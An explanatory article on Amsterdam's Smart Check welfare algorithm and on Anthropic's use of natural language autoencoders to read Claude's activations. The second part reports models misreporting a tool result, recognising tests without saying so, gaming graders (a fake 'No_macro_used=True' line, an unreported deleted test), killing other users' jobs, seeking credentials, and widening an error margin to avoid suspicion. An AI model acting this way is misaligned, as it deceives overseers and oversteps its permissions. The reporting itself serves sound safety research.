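Amnesty International (2023) recommended that the Dutch government ban black-box algorithms. Such a ban would have stopped Rotterdam's model but not Smart Check, which failed even though it was readable.

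### Objections that no test could answer

The city consulted many people while it built Smart Check. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-person group that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, did not.

City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Council members persuaded staff to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022, the members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They considered it disproportionate to screen everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

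De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too afraid of another scandal. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over an earlier one, in which it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, but did not see this as a reason to use a model.

De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended tool for responsible AI on a project that was a bad idea from the start. He questioned whether a government may judge people by the past behaviour of others. Testing error rates cannot settle that question, because a model with equal error rates would still judge people this way. He also suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

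Elected politicians had little chance to consider such objections. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years. She felt that they were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. Amsterdam's court of audit made a similar criticism in 2023, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, which de Zwart used to run. The auditors considered whether to use certain algorithms a political choice, but found that the city's leaders were not making it.

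Bagchi also found in Smart Check's documents that applicants had filled in 95% of the forms unclearly or incompletely. She asks why the city did not fix this simpler problem first, since it might then not have needed to profile applicants.

### What Dutch cities have done since

Harry Bodaar, Amsterdam's welfare policy adviser, said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. It still uses algorithms for other purposes. Since July 2025, one tool has picked out people who qualify for relief from municipal taxes, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. Staff make the final decision. The tool selects people for help rather than investigation, but a mistake can still delay or deny that help.

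Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports in 2023 that it was redesigning its score to be transparent, easy to explain and free of any appearance of bias, but it declined to share details of the new model. The city has an advisory council of academic experts, the Algoritmeadviesraad, which began work in 2022. Bagchi reports that Rotterdam's court of audit has nevertheless identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms there.

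It is hard to tell how other cities vet their models. Bagchi asked the ten largest for their assessments of algorithms used to profile people or detect fraud, and could analyse documents from only four. Most of the 11 systems she examined followed fairly simple rules. The national register is voluntary, and Breda had no entries, although journalists had found that it used data without a legal basis to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods.

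Entries in the register can also mislead. Smart Check's entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still says that it treats groups more equally than caseworkers do and assesses applications better. The entry leaves out the pilot's results. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that government auditors found similar gaps when they checked 37 entries by national organisations. The entries listed almost only advantages, and two thirds left the field for impact assessments empty. The auditors also looked at how eight organisations used the government's guidelines for algorithms, and found that six had barely known the guidelines existed.

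The debts that Smart Check was supposed to prevent remain a problem. Jansen (2026), in *Hoe gemeenten inwoners opzadelen met onnodige bijstandsschulden*, reports that Dutch municipalities themselves often put people on low incomes into debt, and that more leniency and a better application process would make large repayments less likely.

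## Examining Claude Opus 4.6 from the inside before release

Amsterdam's staff could read every curve in their model and still had to count its mistakes to find the bias. Nobody can read a large language model that way, so developers vet one mainly by giving it tasks and checking what it does. But a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, therefore also examined the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates activations into English. The method helped the researchers explain two faults, and its translations suggested that the model often recognised tests without saying so.

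### Turning activations into text and back

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a new list of activations for every token. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser describes one of these lists in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the same information.

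Training works in four steps:

1. The researchers run ordinary text through Claude and record the activations h for one token at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of Claude, receives h in place of a word in its instructions and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of Claude cut off after the same layer, reads z and produces its own version of the activations, R(z).
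4. The software adjusts the reconstructor to bring R(z) closer to h. It adjusts the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that favours descriptions from which the reconstructor did well.

Both models are working to reduce the same loss,

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

which is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. The researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activations, h̄:

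share of variance recovered = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share is 0.7. The paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions left out a substantial part of what was in the activations.

Training fails when it starts from plain copies of Claude, because the verbaliser then writes nonsense. So the researchers first had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read text excerpts and list what a language model would probably be keeping track of at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these lists, which brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then began the four steps.

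Anthropic points out that only trained researchers can interpret the output of earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders, whereas anyone can read a paragraph of English. But a description can be easy to read and still misrepresent what is happening inside the model.

### How reliable the descriptions are

The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the two models could have developed a private code that people would misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered text, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

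The descriptions contain some false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Descriptions were right about a passage's general theme more often than about details such as names and quotations. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears only once.

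They also tried a version of the erasure test, deleting one statement at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether any single statement was true.

All these checks compare statements about the text Claude was reading with the text itself. The researchers could not check descriptions of what Claude was computing this way, and the verbaliser, itself a language model, might guess at something the activations do not contain. They therefore used other evidence to check what the descriptions suggested.

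### English questions with Russian answers

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the user had written only in English. In one of these conversations, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The word doesn't seem to have been the trigger, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

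The researchers then studied five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. In every case, the descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model began writing it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating faint cues as signs that the user's native language was not English.

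A model could learn to do this if guessing the user's native language helped it during training. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

The fault was clear from the wrong-language answers without examining the activations, and the descriptions suggested where to look for the cause. An engineer might also have found the faulty examples by checking whether each question and its answer were in the same language. The paper does not report whether removing the examples stopped the switching, so the evidence for the cause is good but incomplete.

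### A rigged calculation

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. In one example, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

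The number was right, but the user would wrongly believe it came from the tool. The same behaviour would have produced a wrong answer if the model had made a mistake and the tool had not.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature found by a sparse autoencoder contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. This early answer contributed more to the final answer than the tool's result did, though both contributed.

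Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

The transcript showed that the model had misreported the tool's result, but not why. Further behavioural tests could have provided some evidence about the cause. For example, if the model relies on answers it has already worked out, it should misreport results less often on problems too hard to solve without the tool.

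### Editing a description to change the output

If a description captures something the model uses, changing it should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, Δ, between the two sets of rebuilt activations. While the model processed the end of the first line, they changed its activations to

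h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. Adding a direction to a model's activations in this way is known as steering. Karvonen and Marks edited activations too, but they removed differences along directions for race and gender.

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd or incoherent. The researchers suggest that the plan for the rhyme may be spread over several tokens, or may matter more at another layer.

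The couplet is also weak evidence because the edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and used that change to steer the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

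This edit changed only the parts of the descriptions about the reward, which suggests that the descriptions had captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### Signs that the model recognised a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer. The test puts the model in a fictional company, where it learns that the engineer, Kyle, plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

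If the model recognised the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real company. To find out how often this happened, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and generated a description for each token. A language model then judged whether any of the descriptions indicated a test. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

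A conversation counted as positive if even one of its 50 descriptions was positive, which makes false alarms more likely. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5% of conversations would count by mistake. The researchers therefore also examined 50 real conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Two counted as positive, and both were about designing tests for AI.

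The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 sets of test tasks, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the paper, gives the rate as 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

The method can also miss awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned a test in its output more often than the descriptions indicated one. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and only 50 random tokens were sampled. If 1% of the tokens showed awareness, the sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Even for tokens next to an explicit mention of a test, the descriptions did not indicate one.

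### Checking without knowing the right answer

Nobody can directly observe whether a model treats a conversation as a test, so the researchers had no right answers to compare the descriptions with. Instead, they checked whether the measured rate changed as expected in three situations.

The simplest comparison was between tests and real use. The rate was generally higher in tests, as it should be, but tests also differ from real conversations in subject and style.

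They then steered the model using a direction they had found by comparing prompts that announced a test with similar prompts that did not. In all six sets of tasks they tried, steering towards this direction raised the rate and steering away from it lowered the rate. This shows that the verbaliser can detect the idea of a test when someone adds it to the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the verbaliser detects the idea when it arises naturally.

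Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts in 11 sets of tasks to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had made in the lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in every set, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This check is more informative than the steering because they changed only the prompts and did not manipulate the activations directly.

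Together, the checks support using the measure to compare tests with each other, but they do not show that a rate of 20% means the model recognised a fifth of the tests.

The researchers could also have asked the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. However, the question might prompt it to notice clues it had not used before, and a deceptive model could give a false answer.

### What test awareness does to the results

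Anthropic made similar measurements on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its abilities and safety, states that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. In these tests, another AI system plays the user and makes up the setting, and one investigation can contain dozens of separate conversations. The rate depends heavily on what one counts.

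| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Single responses in the tests | 7.6%, and another 9.4% unclear |
| Separate conversations in the tests | 28.7% |
| Whole investigations | More than half |
| Single responses in real use of Claude Code | About 0.3% |

The headline figure of 29% therefore appears to refer to individual conversations. Some of the awareness in whole investigations may come from later conversations with more open discussion of the testing.

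Anthropic also used a probe to look for test awareness, but the probe's results were noisy and only weakly related to those from the descriptions. Because there was no known correct answer to check either method against, this disagreement leaves some doubt about the measured rates.

A high rate matters only if recognising a test changes what the model does. To find out, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from directions related to tests and monitoring and repeated the behavioural tests. The steered model mentioned tests less often and behaved somewhat worse. It became more willing to help with harmful requests, while deception increased only slightly. It still behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Steering in random directions had smaller effects or none.

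Anthropic had found a similar pattern in earlier models. The results suggest that ordinary behavioural tests somewhat overstate how safe these models are, though not drastically in the situations tested. Steering could also have affected behaviour in other ways, since the same directions may carry information the model needs to recognise a harmful request.

### Reasoning about the grader during training

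The descriptions also indicated that Mythos Preview sometimes took account of how its work would be graded. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, which are small scripts that automate steps in a program. The model used one anyway and added a line with no function, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its code. The descriptions referred to a trick to mislead a checker, but the model's written reasoning did not mention grading.

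In another task, the model had to fix five failing tests of a program without changing any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its final report. Descriptions of about a tenth of the tokens referred to a grader, including worries about a penalty for deleting tests.

A reviewer could have found the misleading line and the deleted file by reading the transcripts. The descriptions added evidence about why the model did these things. A sparse autoencoder detected signs of deliberate rule-breaking in the file-deletion case but nothing about a grader. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often, but did not test whether the grading influenced the model's actions.

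### Auditing agents and a planted flaw

To test whether the method helps uncover an unknown flaw, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, that researchers had deliberately trained to have one. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

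The investigators were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the flawed model and use tools. They had to find the model's odd behaviours and what caused them. A report succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its behaviours exploited errors in reward models.

Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations sometimes succeeded. In a typical case, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found a description linking the chocolate to known reward-model errors. The autoencoder was not trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the flawed model, which had learned from them. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed individual preferences but not what connected them.

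The descriptions raised the success rate of agents that could also search all the flawed model's training data, but did not help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages because they expected the flaw to come from there.

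The descriptions mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause, just as they helped engineers trace the Russian answers to faulty training data. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

In the trial, the researchers also read activations from a layer where earlier work had located information about reward-model errors. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and the choice can affect what they find. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed some of the preferences but not their common cause. The agents also knew from the start that the model had a flaw, so the trial does not show whether the descriptions would make anyone suspect one.

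### How the findings entered the release decisions

The examination of Opus 4.6 was part of a broader assessment, before its release, of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this assessment as comprehensive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain how the descriptions helped to diagnose faults and reveal the model's awareness of being tested, but not how much these findings influenced the decision to release it.

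Anthropic released the model, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision in *Claude Opus 4.6*. But he thought the company's process was breaking down and might not lead to the right decision for a more capable model.

Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals at an earlier stage, when deciding whether its own staff could use the model widely. The company feared the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours for a safety review. About a dozen groups of checks ran in parallel. One repeated the behavioural tests while steering the model away from test awareness. The review found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

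The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model. For instance, a researcher asked an early version to stop one testing job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Other early versions searched for passwords and other credentials they were not supposed to have. Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model enough in long working sessions, where such behaviour was most likely. Rare behaviour also takes many test runs to find, and the reviewers had only a day.

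Activations were more useful for investigating incidents afterwards. In one case, an early version of the model was not allowed to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but it ran too broad a search, which displayed them. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features related to cheating became active only after the answer appeared, which suggests that the model found it by accident. The model's written reasoning was enough to show that it was trying to avoid suspicion.

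In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave a limited number of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. The main reason was the model's ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software, which ordinary capability tests had revealed. The measurements of test awareness had a supporting role. Anthropic considered a rate of 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe that it had a reasonably complete understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. It did not say what rate would have been too high.

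### A developer examining its own product

Anthropic has a commercial interest in selling the models, and it also built them, invented the method, interpreted the results and decided whether to release them. It used Claude models for much of the work. One wrote the summaries that started the autoencoder's training, another judged whether the descriptions were true, and Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports on the flawed model. Researchers checked some of these judgements by hand, but if the models tend to miss the same errors, using one to check another may not reveal them.

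The company has published findings that reflect badly on its models, which is some evidence of openness. It also released the training code and finished autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method there, but they cannot use it on Claude without access to its activations. In Amsterdam, officials ran the journalists' tests on data the city could not share. A developer could similarly run outsiders' tests on its models' activations.

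Anthropic checked the features of Mythos Preview for signs of trouble during training and sometimes fixed the problems it found, but it did not train the model directly on those signals. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* explains that a model rewarded when descriptions of its activations look harmless might learn to produce harmless-looking descriptions without behaving any better.

The method also requires a lot of computation, which limits who can use it and how much they can examine. For Gemma-3-27B, a widely used open model, the main stage of the method's training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Long sessions, in which Mythos Preview behaved worst, are therefore the hardest to examine completely.

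Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, someone could train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret trigger, and the model might be unable to describe that trigger. Other methods might still detect it in the activations.

### Monitoring models in use

Other developers have also moved towards practical uses of these methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now focuses on solving specific safety problems. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's earlier study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the cases that had influenced him.

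In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. His team now favours research that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who can read only a model's output may therefore miss more.

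Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. In *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.
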